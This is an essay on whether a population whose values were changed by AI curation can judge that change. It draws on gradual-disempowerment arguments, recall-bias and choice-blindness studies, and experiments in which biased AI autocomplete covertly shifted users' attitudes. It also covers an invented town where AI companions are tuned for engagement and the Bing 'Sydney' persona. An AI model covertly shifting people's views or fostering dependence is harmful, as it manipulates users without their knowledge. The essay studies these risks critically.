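# Self-endorsing value change: can a changed population judge its own drift?

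## The problem: values that approve of their own formation

Self-endorsing value change is a change in what people care about that the same people approve of once it has happened. Philosophers have long known versions of this puzzle. Converts are glad they converted, and adults tend to approve of the upbringing that gave them their values. The puzzle has returned in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now choose much of what people read, watch and listen to, and write some of it. If that changes a population's values, the people best placed to report on the change are also the people it happened to. Their approval must count for something, but it is hard to say how much, or what else could settle whether anything was lost.

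### Terms

Value change is a lasting change in what people hold to be good, important or worth wanting. A man who put his career ahead of his children for twenty years, and now consistently puts them first, has changed a value. A commuter who switches from the car to the train after learning that the train is quicker has changed only a belief. When a population's values change without anyone having decided that they should, the change is value drift. The term is neutral, since a population can drift into something better.

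Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a value or of having come to hold it. A person can approve of one without the other. For example, a woman may be glad of her faith and still resent the boarding school that drilled it into her.

A standpoint is the set of values someone uses to judge a change. If a village gives up its Sunday rest and opens the shops, the grandparents may judge this by the values the village used to have, the grandchildren by the ones they grew up with, and a visitor by a third set, even though they all agree on the facts.

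AI curation is when AI systems select, rank or generate what people read, watch, hear and talk to. Examples include a music app choosing the next song and an AI system generating a chat character for a lonely user.

A baseline, the thing a change is compared with, can be either a record or an estimate. Suppose a boy takes a medicine from age eight to twelve, and his parents want to know whether it affected his growth. His measured height at eight is a record. To judge the medicine's effect, his parents need an estimate of the height he would have reached at twelve without it. With values, the record is what people said before the influence began, and the estimate is how their values would have developed without it. Values would change anyway, so one cannot determine the influence's effect from the record alone.

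Two terms from philosophy also recur. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* defines an adaptive preference as one shaped by a person's available options. The fox in the fable has one when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes what they care about. Falling in love for the first time or becoming a parent may do both.

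### The argument in steps

1. Culture shapes what people value. (Empirical.)
2. AI systems select and produce a growing part of culture. (Empirical.)
3. People judge a change, including a change in their own values, by the values they have when they judge it. (Philosophical.)
4. So if AI curation changes a population's values, the changed population may approve of a change that its members would earlier have called a loss. (A philosophical inference; whether it has happened in a given place is an empirical matter.)

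Hardly anyone disputes the first step in a weak form, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) defends a strong form. The review describes each mind as tracing a path through a shared field of meanings, which is itself the sum of those paths, so culture and thought make each other. The findings it presents first concern concepts, scientific discoveries and political attitudes. In one, researchers used a language model (an AI system that generates text) trained on writing from an earlier period to forecast what partisans would argue in later crises. This is decent evidence that a culture constrains what its members will think next, but weaker evidence about what they will care about, which the argument depends on.

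On the second step, *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper on policy, distinguishes three ways in which AI systems displace people. They produce stories, images and music that are cheaper than human work and better fitted to the individual. They select which works reach whom. And they take part in conversation, as companians, therapists and debating partners, where people used to work out their values with other people. The third is the main novelty, since earlier technologies such as the printing press could not converse. The direction of the second step is clear enough, but its size has not yet been measured. Sahoo proposes an index of how much widely consumed culture people make themselves, how much of the selection they do, and how much they talk to each other rather than to machines. The figures would come from compulsory quarterly reports, which are also only proposed so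 far.

The third step is easy to overstate. People have to judge a change by their present values, but they can still regret it, because they have many values and these seldom all change together. Someone who has come to care less about friendship may still care about honesty, and may be appalled to learn that the company whose app brought about the change had lied about its purpose.

That is why the conclusion is qualified with "may". Sahoo draws a stronger one. The paper warns of a reflexivity problem, in which cultural drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss that would motivate resistance", but it also claims without qualification that people can recognise economic and political disempowerment while they undergo it and cannot recognise the cultural kind. Sahoo infers that boycotts, elections and public consultation will not be enough, and that safeguards have to come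 before the change. The four steps do not support so sharp a contrast. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios of this sort for counting only the feedback that speeds up change and for treating society as a passive recipient. People who feel that a freedom is under threat often push back, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička thinks it equally plausible that some people will come to prefer AI companionship to human relationships and that others will resist it. If so, the typical result is a divided population, some of whose members still hold the old values and can say what they think has been lost.

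### Culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*

One of the two scenarios Jedlička examines comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture without AI systems suddenly seizing power, because all three would come to depend less on people.

Kulveit and colleagues' chapter on culture borrows its framework from the study of evolution. Beliefs, practices, values and works of art are "variants", which spread or die out. Some, such as recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses, much as parasites live off a host. On this account, harmful variants stayed within bounds because every variant needed human hosts. Communities with useful customs did well and kept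 those customs going, while communities with ruinous customs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and their customs disappeared too. The chapter calls this a kind of guardrail and grants that it was far from perfect. People also steered culture deliberately, through education, criticism and content moderation.

Earlier technologies such as the printing press and the video camera changed how people made and spread culture, but culture still could not spread without people. The authors argue that AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in cultural evolution. An ideology that harms its followers badly enough eventually runs out of them, but one that AI systems write, select and pass on would not need human followers.

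They expect two further changes. Selection may begin to favour whatever AI systems can easily process and transmit, and culture may begin to change faster than people can learn what is bad for them. Their example of the first is "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, though they admit it did little harm. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

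In the milder of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, culture made for people thrives, but AI systems generate most of it, and AI companions serve as colleagues, advisers, partners and therapists. They do not call this obviously bad in itself, but their concern is that people would be much less able to steer culture.

But the guardrail was coarse. It removed customs that wrecked whole communities, and it probably did so slowly. A community whose members came to care less for friendship, but who went on farming, trading and raising children, would have survived. The argument from human hosts therefore applies to catastrophic cultures, but much less to people who gradually drift away from something worth keeping.

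A footnote to the chapter acknowledges that culture actively shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. For example, the modern Western idea of individuality and freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. Even so, the footnote claims, "we can still meaningfully analyze how different cultural patterns affect human welfare."

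That sentence matters a great deal, but the footnote gives no argument for it. Elsewhere the paper defines the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. By that measure, a culture that changed people's wants to match whatever was on offer would be perfectly aligned. For the footnote to help, welfare has to mean something other than satisfied wants, such as health, how people feel from day to day, or what they are able to do. One can object that choosing any of these measures already expresses a set of values. The claim is still plausible in some cases, since a custom that shortens people's lives by ten years is bad from almost any standpoint. It is harder to rely on when the question is what place friendship should have in a life.

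*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post whose author labels it very rough, makes a different objection to the chapter. The critic grants that AI systems may dominate the supply of culture, but argues that people will dominate demand as long as they have most of the money. The critic expects people exploited by AI-made culture to visibly do badly and lose status, so that others, including future generations, copy those who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish. The critic does not claim that this argument is conclusive.

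Kulveit replied in the comments that this view is too economic. Economists mostly treat consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely sets them, so overwhelming power over cultural production amounts to power over demand. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that, he said, often influence right-wing American discourse on Twitter, although the people behind them have almost no economic power. The critic answered that humans will own the AI systems that produce the culture, and so will control this influence on preferences too. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, another post in the debate, objects to the habit of defending one social system by appealing to another, because declining reliance on people weakens all of them at once.

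The point about ownership offers little reassurance, because the people whose values change may not be the people who own the systems. The argument from copying is better, but it depends heavily on the word "visibly". Onlookers would probably still notice addiction, debt and illness. But if their idea of doing well has also changed, they will copy whoever does well by the new standard, and do so with a clear conscience, whether or not that standard is an improvement.

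### The opposite danger

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in the essay series *The Value Change Problem* that keeping people's values where they are is not the safe course. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are problematic while others are not, and AI systems can affect how they change. Ammann concludes that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want them to, has to guard against two risks. AI systems may cause illegitimate value change, and they may also block legitimate value change.

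The second risk gets less attention. A recommendation system that keeps serving a young man what he liked at fourteen may prevent him from finding out what he would have cared about at twenty. Nobody would see any drift in his case, and he might be perfectly content. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. Since preventing change can do harm just as causing it can, it would be a mistake to treat every departure from the recorded baseline as damage.

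### An invented town

A made-up example helps keep these questions apart. In a town of 1,000 adults, AI characters that are always free to talk and endlessly patient become common over ten years. A researcher asks the same 1,000 people in year 0 and again in year 10 whether friendship with people should come before companionship with AI characters. Anyone who does not say yes counts as a no.

| | Yes in year 10 | No in year 10 | Total |
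|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in year 0 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| No in year 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

So 400 people switched, and nobody moved the other way. The researcher asks those 400 whether, thinking it over, they approve of having switched, and 340 of them (85%) say they do.

The scenario is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people can't easily get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from others, and that AI systems can readily supply something like it. Jedlička notes that there is not yet conclusive evidence on whether such companions replace human company over the long run. The town example assumes an answer for the sake of argument.

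Two different histories fit these figures. In one, many of the 400 had been lonely or had kept up friendships mainly out of duty. The characters gave them good company, and they realized they had overrated what they had before. In the other, the firm behind the characters tuned the characters to keep users talking. People let their friends drop, human company became harder to find, and they learned to prefer what was left. In both histories 340 people say they are glad, and even if all 400 said so, we couldn't tell from their answers which history was true.

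The change also affects people who did not switch. The 300 who put friendship first in both years now live among neighbours who have less time for them, and they may have lost something even if the 400 who switched gained. The 60 who regret switching may have noticed a real loss, or may simply be nostalgic. A town vote would not help much either, because the result would flip from 700–300 in year 0 to 300–700 in year 10.

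To judge whether this is a loss, it would help to know how the 400 came to switch, whether they could still have human company if they wanted it, and how they are faring by some measure other than their own verdict. It would also help to hear from people who have lived for years with each kind of company, or from people in another town where the characters never caught on. But each kind of evidence depends on a standard of its own, and anyone in this town is entitled to ask where that standard came from.

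## Finding out whether values changed when people misremember what they valued

The researcher in the invented town had kept people's answers from year 0, so she knew that 400 of them had switched. Most people who worry about value drift have no earlier answers to compare against. They notice that friendship seems to count for less than it used to, but asking people whether they have changed works badly, and it tends to work worst for those who have changed most.

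### Reconstructing an old view

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people infer their past attitudes rather than recall them directly. They start from what they think now, consider whether they are likely to have changed on that sort of question, and adjust. A man who assumes that his moral views are stable will report his present view as his old one, even if it has changed. Under the theory, people can also overestimate how much they have changed. A convert who expects conversion to change everything may remember his earlier life as emptier than he found it at the time.

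Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, describe a classic demonstration by Goethals and Reckman from 1973. High school students first said whether they favoured bussing pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. They then discussed the question in small groups of people who agreed with them, plus one member who was working for the experimenters and argued hard for the other side. The students tended to move towards his position. When they tried to recall their original answers, their recollections were closer to their new views than to what they had first said.

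Catching this error takes three measurements: the attitude then, the attitude now, and the attitude as the person now recalls it. Three subtractions follow.

- Real change = now − then
- Remembered change = now − recalled
- Recall error = recalled − then

The real change is the remembered change plus the recall error. Suppose a woman rated the importance of friendship at 9 out of 10 ten years ago, rates it at 4 today, and recalls having said 5. Her rating has fallen by five points, but she remembers a fall of one. The other four points are recall error, which nobody could detect without a record of her original answer.

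Wolfe and Williams took all three measurements. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated on a nine-point scale how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only students with firm views. Between six and eleven weeks later, they gave each student a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, which either agreed or disagreed with the student's view. The students then rated their belief again and handed in the sheet. On a fresh sheet, they tried to circle the number they had first circled. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the table, low numbers mean a firm view on either side, and higher numbers mean a weaker or reversed view.

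| Experiment and text | Then | Now | Recalled | Real change | Remembered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 1, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 2, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

On average, students who read a disagreeing text remembered about a quarter of their change. That slightly overstates the problem, because some people picked for their extreme answers will move towards the middle next time whatever they read. Students whose text agreed with them did move a little. After subtracting their figures, students failed to remember roughly two-thirds of the change that the disagreeing text caused. How well students understood or remembered the text made no detectable difference to how well they recalled their old belief.

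This was a belief about whether spanking works, and Wolfe and Williams distinguish beliefs from attitudes. But there is little reason to expect people to remember their old values any better, and the studies of politics suggest they don't.

### Elections and the pandemic

Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2022), in *From Primary to Presidency*, questioned 602 US citizens at three points during the 2016 presidential election. A contested primary is a good setting for studying how people remember their old opinions, because people who argue against a candidate in spring may have to vote for that candidate in November. Across parties, participants who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their current one than it had been. They were largely unaware of this bias and rejected the suggestion that they might have it.

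People can misremember their earlier views within about two weeks. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, questioned 243 US voters a week before the 2024 election and again about a week after it, when they asked them to repeat their earlier answers regardless of what they thought now. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, and Trump voters remembered predicting a fairer one. These errors fit the usual pull of memory towards present opinion. But Harris voters also remembered being more optimistic than they had been, although they were now unhappy with the result. The researchers suggest that this memory helped to explain how they felt. A researcher without records of the original answers therefore can't correct recalled ones by shifting them all a fixed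 distance away from present opinion.

The largest of these projects is *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023), which reports four studies with 10,776 participants in 11 countries. The first study, in late 2022, resurveyed 1,644 German adults who had answered questions in 2020 or early 2021 about the risk of infection, trust in government and science, and mask wearing. The infection risk they remembered perceiving tracked their current estimate, with no detectable main effect of their original estimate. Vaccinated people had rated the risk 3.68 on a seven-point scale but remembered rating it 4.30. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with being unvaccinated remembered a lower risk than they had reported.

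Sprengholz and colleagues then tried to correct the error. In a study of 3,105 people in Germany and Austria, they told one group how biased other people's recall was, and offered another group better odds in a €100 raffle for accurate answers. Neither made a significant difference. In a later study of 906 vaccinated Germans, they offered a chance to win €25 that was higher the closer the recalled answer was to the true one. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. The same incentive had no significant effect on how well people recalled the time of day at which they had taken the earlier survey, and the researchers conclude that the distortion is partly motivated. But their tests could not entirely rule out a small effect on recall of the time of day too. Still, if money improves recall of past attitudes at all, people must retain some memory of them.

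The fourth study is weaker evidence about memory. In the ten countries they surveyed, the researchers had no earlier answers from the same people, so they asked new respondents how the population had felt at the start of the pandemic. They call this a noisy proxy.

### The town without its records

Suppose the researcher in the town had lost the answers from year 0 and had to rely on recall. Of the 400 people who switched, 260 say they have always thought as they do now. The other 140 remember putting friendship first, and so do the 300 who still do. If everyone else remembers correctly, 440 of the 1,000 report having once put friendship first, and the share appears to have fallen from 44 to 30 per cent. The lost answers would have shown a fall from 70 to 30 per cent, so relying on recall would miss 26 of the 40 percentage points.

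Misremembering also affects the approval figures. In the original case, 340 of the 400 switchers approved of the switch. If 260 of the 400 don't believe they switched, at least 200 people must be in both groups. They can only have approved because someone showed them their old answers. Otherwise, they would have said there was nothing to approve of.

Asking people about their neighbours has the same problem. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, asked Americans to estimate how public opinion had moved over the decades on a range of issues, and compared the estimates with polls taken at the time. People were often wrong about how far opinion had moved, and tended to imagine the past as more conservative than it was. They seem to have relied on a general idea of the past, much as individuals do when recalling their own. The townspeople might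 do the same and describe a golden age of friendship that never existed, or a lonely and backward time from which the AI characters rescued them, and either story would feel like common knowledge.

### Defending answers they never gave

Asking people for their reasons may not show whether they held a view before the interview. Experiments on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that an outcome doesn't match what they chose, undermine the assumption that someone who can explain a view at length already held it.

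Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9 on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard. One statement was that governments ought to be permitted to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering the same statements with their meaning reversed. The original ratings remained on the page, so a person who had rejected surveillance now appeared to have rejected a ban on it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

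People corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, including those where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the volunteers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters working from transcripts judged that 53 per cent of the volunteers argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. The accepted reversals moved the answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals even where they had originally chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better, but those who were politically active caught more of the reversals on current issues.

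The experiment shows that a fluent defence of a position is poor evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier, let alone ten years earlier. It is not enough to conclude that the volunteers had no moral views, because they had just filled in the form themselves and had good reason to trust it. Most people who noticed a mismatch assumed that they had misread the question. Hall and colleagues also resist that conclusion, partly because it would discredit most of the surveys in use.

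Hall and colleagues wondered whether the false answers might have lasted if they hadn't told people about the trick. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, tested this with 140 people and then repeated the experiment with 232. They secretly altered some of the participants' answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the researchers asked the same questions a week later, attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for those answers, so it seems that people can come to hold a view by arguing for it. A survey interviewer who shows people an earlier answer, whether real or false, may therefore change the answer they give next.

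### Biased autocomplete

In these experiments, people were influenced by a confederate, an author or a magic trick. The most direct evidence on AI systems comes from writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. The researchers compared them with people who had written unaided, so they could detect an effect on the group but not how any one person changed.

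Several of the same researchers followed up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

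In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another could press the tab key to accept autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to favour testing. A third read the AI system's arguments as a fixed list before writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the autocomplete ended up almost half a point more in favour of testing than people who wrote unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

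Yet the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions also moved, which is a little puzzling if the effect comes from putting the system's words into one's own essay. Perhaps people have to respond to a suggestion that appears mid-sentence, even if they reject it, whereas they can read a list beforehand without responding to it. People who accept no suggestions may also differ in other ways, because they weren't randomly assigned to that group.

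The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, was better suited to this question because the researchers had recorded everyone's attitudes weeks earlier. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from the newer GPT-4. Their attitudes moved from where they had been weeks earlier towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not.

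Few of them noticed. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Someone who only asked them whether the software had changed their minds would have concluded that it hadn't.

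In the second experiment, warning some people beforehand that the suggestions would be biased did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards that they had been. The researchers had expected a warning to help, as warnings have with misinformation. "Nothing helped", the senior author, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This is the most worrying of the results, because it means people can know about a bias and still be unable to correct for it. It fits the COVID-19 studies, where telling people about recall bias did not improve their recall. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI system, which in effect gives him a small baseline of his own.

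One can object that the researchers built the bias in on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, partly answers this by noting that even models that look neutral have systematic political and moral leanings, and that any assistant inevitably presents some arguments and framings over others. That makes some influence likely outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether the leanings of different products cancel out.

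The experiments have two larger limitations. First, the researchers measured attitudes shortly after the writing, so we don't know whether the shift lasted, as value change must under the earlier definition. Nobody has measured the effect of months of daily use either. Second, attitudes toward policies can change without any change in values. A person might turn against fracking because she has come to care more about the landscape, or because she has read that it pollutes wells, and only the first is a change in what she values. The death penalty is closer to a question of value, though people also disagree about whether it deters crime. The experiments therefore establish that an AI system can change people's stated attitudes without their noticing, but it is still only a reasonable guess that it can change their values in the same way.

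### Asking the same people again

Researchers can avoid relying on recall by running a panel study, in which they put the same questions to the same people at intervals and keep each person's answers. The study has to start before the influence arrives, which is harder than it sounds. If the researchers had instead drawn a fresh sample in year 10, they would have learned that the town went from 70 to 30 per cent, but not that 400 people moved one way and nobody moved the other way. The totals would be the same if 500 people had given up on friendship and 100 had come round to it.

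People don't drop out of panels at random. Suppose 200 of the 400 switchers had stopped answering surveys by year 10, perhaps because they had withdrawn from most human contact. The remaining 800 people would show a fall from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent, which is 25 points instead of 40. Researchers can compare the year-0 answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed, but that won't show what those who left came to think. Repeated questioning may also make people think harder about friendship. And a panel of people who were adults in year 0 includes nobody who grew up with the characters.

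The stored answer can also mislead, because it records what someone ticked on one afternoon. In real data, some people would appear to switch in each direction through carelessness or mood. Asking everyone twice within a few weeks in year 0 gives an estimate of this noise, and only movement well beyond it should count as change. In year 10, the researcher should ask people for their present view first, then for the view they remember holding in year 0, and show them their old answer last, since the choice-blindness experiments suggest that seeing it could alter the other two answers.

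The questions should keep their original wording, because even a small change of phrase can shift answers. People should also answer by ticking boxes rather than writing, because AI help can change how a writer's opinions come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judge the writers. With AI help, writers came across as more opinionated and more competent, among other things. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. If the townspeople wrote their year-0 answers alone and their year-10 answers with an assistant, the researcher might mistake the assistant's influence on the writing for a change in values.

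But the same wording can mean different things in different years. In year 0, "companionship with AI characters" might have meant talking to a clumsy chatbot, and by year 10 it might mean talking to something that remembers your mother's illness and asks after her. Someone who ranked friends above AI characters in year 0 but not in year 10 may have kept the same values and changed her mind only about what the characters can offer. People may also start to use the points of a scale differently, a known problem in wellbeing surveys.

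A partial check is to write short cases in year 0 and ask people about them then and again in year 10. For example, a man cancels dinner with an old friend, who was looking forward to it, because he would rather spend the evening with an AI character whose company he prefers. Did he do anything wrong? The researcher can describe what the character can do, so that people judge the same character each time, and can ask some of them to explain what they took "friend" to mean. If judgements of the case change along with answers to the general question, a change in values is the more likely explanation. If only the general answers change, the words have probably changed meaning. The check is only partial because the cases also date, and a reader in year 0 has to imagine a companion that a reader in year 10 talks to every evening.

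## What approval after the change can show

Suppose the researcher shows the 400 switchers their old answers, and they accept that their values changed. She asks again whether they approve of the change, and 340 still say yes. They are no longer misremembering their old values, so if their approval is poor evidence, it must be for some other reason.

### Judging an experience by the values it produced

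L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which prompted most of the recent discussion, is about decisions such as whether to have a first child.

1. Some experiences are transformative. Tasting durian, a fruit that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses as an example, only teaches you what it is like, but having a child often changes what you care about too.
2. To choose sensibly between two lives, a person has to estimate what each would be worth to her.
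3. Before the experience she can't make that estimate, because she doesn't know what the new life is like or what she will care about when she is living it.
4. Afterwards she knows what it is like, but she judges it by values that the experience gave her.

Asking what she wants to want doesn't help much, because, as *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out, the earlier and later selves may differ in these higher-order preferences too. Many parents, for instance, come to prefer having had the very child they have.

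Philosophers have mostly attacked the claim about ignorance beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, including that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about parenthood, and that someone with a good imagination can extrapolate from babysitting. Paul answers that if a person already knew enough, parenthood was not transformative for her. This answer preserves the claim but makes it apply to fewer people. Chang makes a different objection in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that a transformation caused by an event after the choice poses no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

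Both objections concern the earlier self. Even if the townspeople could have foreseen in year 0 exactly what life with the AI characters would be like, in year 10 they would still judge that life by values they acquired while living it.

### Content either way

Lawyers and economists have faced a more practical form of the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without taking any option away. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test works well in many cases. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine but forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad of them. He would have approved of them beforehand too.

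But Sunstein also imagines Mary, whose health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, which she prefers. In a parallel world, she starts on an expensive plan with better cover and prefers that one. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply the point to life-changing experiences. People might be happy with either choice, in which case the test gives no unique answer.

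The same thing could happen to Ines, one of the 400 switchers. The table shows how she would rate both lives, out of 10, in two imagined versions of the town at year 10.

| | Rated by Ines if the characters came | Rated by Ines if they never came |
|---|---|---|
| Life mostly with AI characters | 8 | 3 |
| Life mostly with human friends | 4 | 8 |

Each Ines gives her own life an 8 and thinks the other would be much worse, so both lives pass the test. Adding up the rows gives 11 for the characters and 12 for the friends, but this assumes that the two women use the scale in the same way and deserve an equal say. Anyone using a formal rule to combine such ratings has to settle both points first. Paul and Sunstein think that looking directly at welfare might break the tie, though they acknowledge serious questions about whether the two lives can be measured on a common scale.

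The test is still useful for ruling things out. Sunstein argues that a nudge fails the test if people dislike where it has taken them. He also recognizes that passing may mean little, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses two ways to make the test stricter. One is to ask people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the result. The researcher should ask this too, although Ines's attitude to being steered may have changed along with her other values.

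The other repair is to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers a life without children until the government nudges him into adopting, after which he loves the child and is glad. Requiring his approval beforehand would have blocked the nudge. Pettigrew argues that this repair doesn't work in general either. For value drift, it has the obvious drawback of letting people veto every change on the basis of their old values. If most people in the town had despised foreigners in year 0, they would have vetoed learning to like them.

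### Harman on being glad later

Pettigrew describes the original test as a third-person version of a familiar way of making decisions, which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In one example, she can either work on a paper or go to a film one evening. She realises that if she works she will be glad tomorrow, and concludes that she should work, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby can reason in the same way, since she knows that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Yet few people think it follows that she should conceive now.

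The young mother is entirely reasonable to be glad that her child exists, and Harman rejects the idea that her gladness is a delusion. If a drug made someone happy with terrible decisions, that happiness would count for nothing. The mother, however, can reasonably be glad of her child while admitting that her own life would have gone better had she waited.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and that she will then be at least as well placed to know and evaluate the facts. The equivalent principle for beliefs has some appeal. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth stays the same, so a better-informed future self is rather like an expert. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves,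 and that changes. The girl does not yet love the child, so she lacks the reason that will later make her preference reasonable.

If the girl waits until her twenties, she will also be glad of the child she has then. Reasoning from her future gladness would therefore require her both to wait and not to wait, so it must be flawed. Harman thinks the girl can still choose wrongly, even though she will be glad either way, because waiting would be much better for her.

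She also can't settle it by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but she would love that child and couldn't bear the thought of it not existing. She would never feel as strongly about having stopped at four. Similarly, a switcher's devotion to an AI character might be more intense than the satisfaction of someone who kept up her friendships, without the switcher's life being better.

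The case of Harman's that is closest to the town doesn't involve a child. Someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She expects the army to make her tough and respectful, and expects that she will come to value being so. Harman thinks it would be a mistake to join for that reason, but admits that this is less obvious here than in her other cases. Harman also considers the objection that her counterexamples only involve preferences based on love. She replies that once a general principle is shown to be false, there is no reason to keep believing it for the remaining cases. That is a fair reply about the principle, but it doesn't make the recruit's later approval worthless, because the recruit may have found out that discipline is worth having.

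Harman thinks that expecting to be glad is usually a good, though not conclusive, reason to act. When she works on the paper, she is glad because it is the better choice. Her partial list of things that undermine the inference includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last two are likely to be common in the town. After ten years, Ines may be attached to a particular character and hardly recognise herself in a woman who spends her evenings with neighbours.

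### Attachment and regret

In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his own book, Wallace (2016) argues that people who love someone affirm that person's existence, and so commit themselves to affirming whatever was necessary for it. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic". To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer that it not have been otherwise, and to regret it fully is to prefer that it had been otherwise. So the young mother can't fully regret her decision to conceive, because without it her child would not exist.

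The commitment extends beyond people's own choices. Someone devoted to an expensive pursuit may have to affirm the unjust social conditions that made it possible. Wallace pessimistically concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming historical atrocities, since the people we love might not exist if those atrocities had never happened.

Wallace does not think that any of this justifies what people affirm. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The View from Here* explains that a person may be unable to regret an action and still believe that it was unjustified at the time. The researcher should therefore ask people whether they would undo the change if they could and, separately, whether it should have happened. A man who has spent eight years of evenings with the same character might answer no to both. If she only asks whether he approves, she may count him among the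 340 and miss his belief that the change should not have happened.

Attachment does not rule out all regret. Harman notes that a parent can love a child and still wish the child had been spared a terrible ordeal, even one that helped make her who she is. Wallace's argument is more convincing where the loved person or thing would not have existed without the regretted event. A switcher who loves a character may have to affirm that some firm built it, but she can still wish the firm had not tuned it to discourage her from going out.

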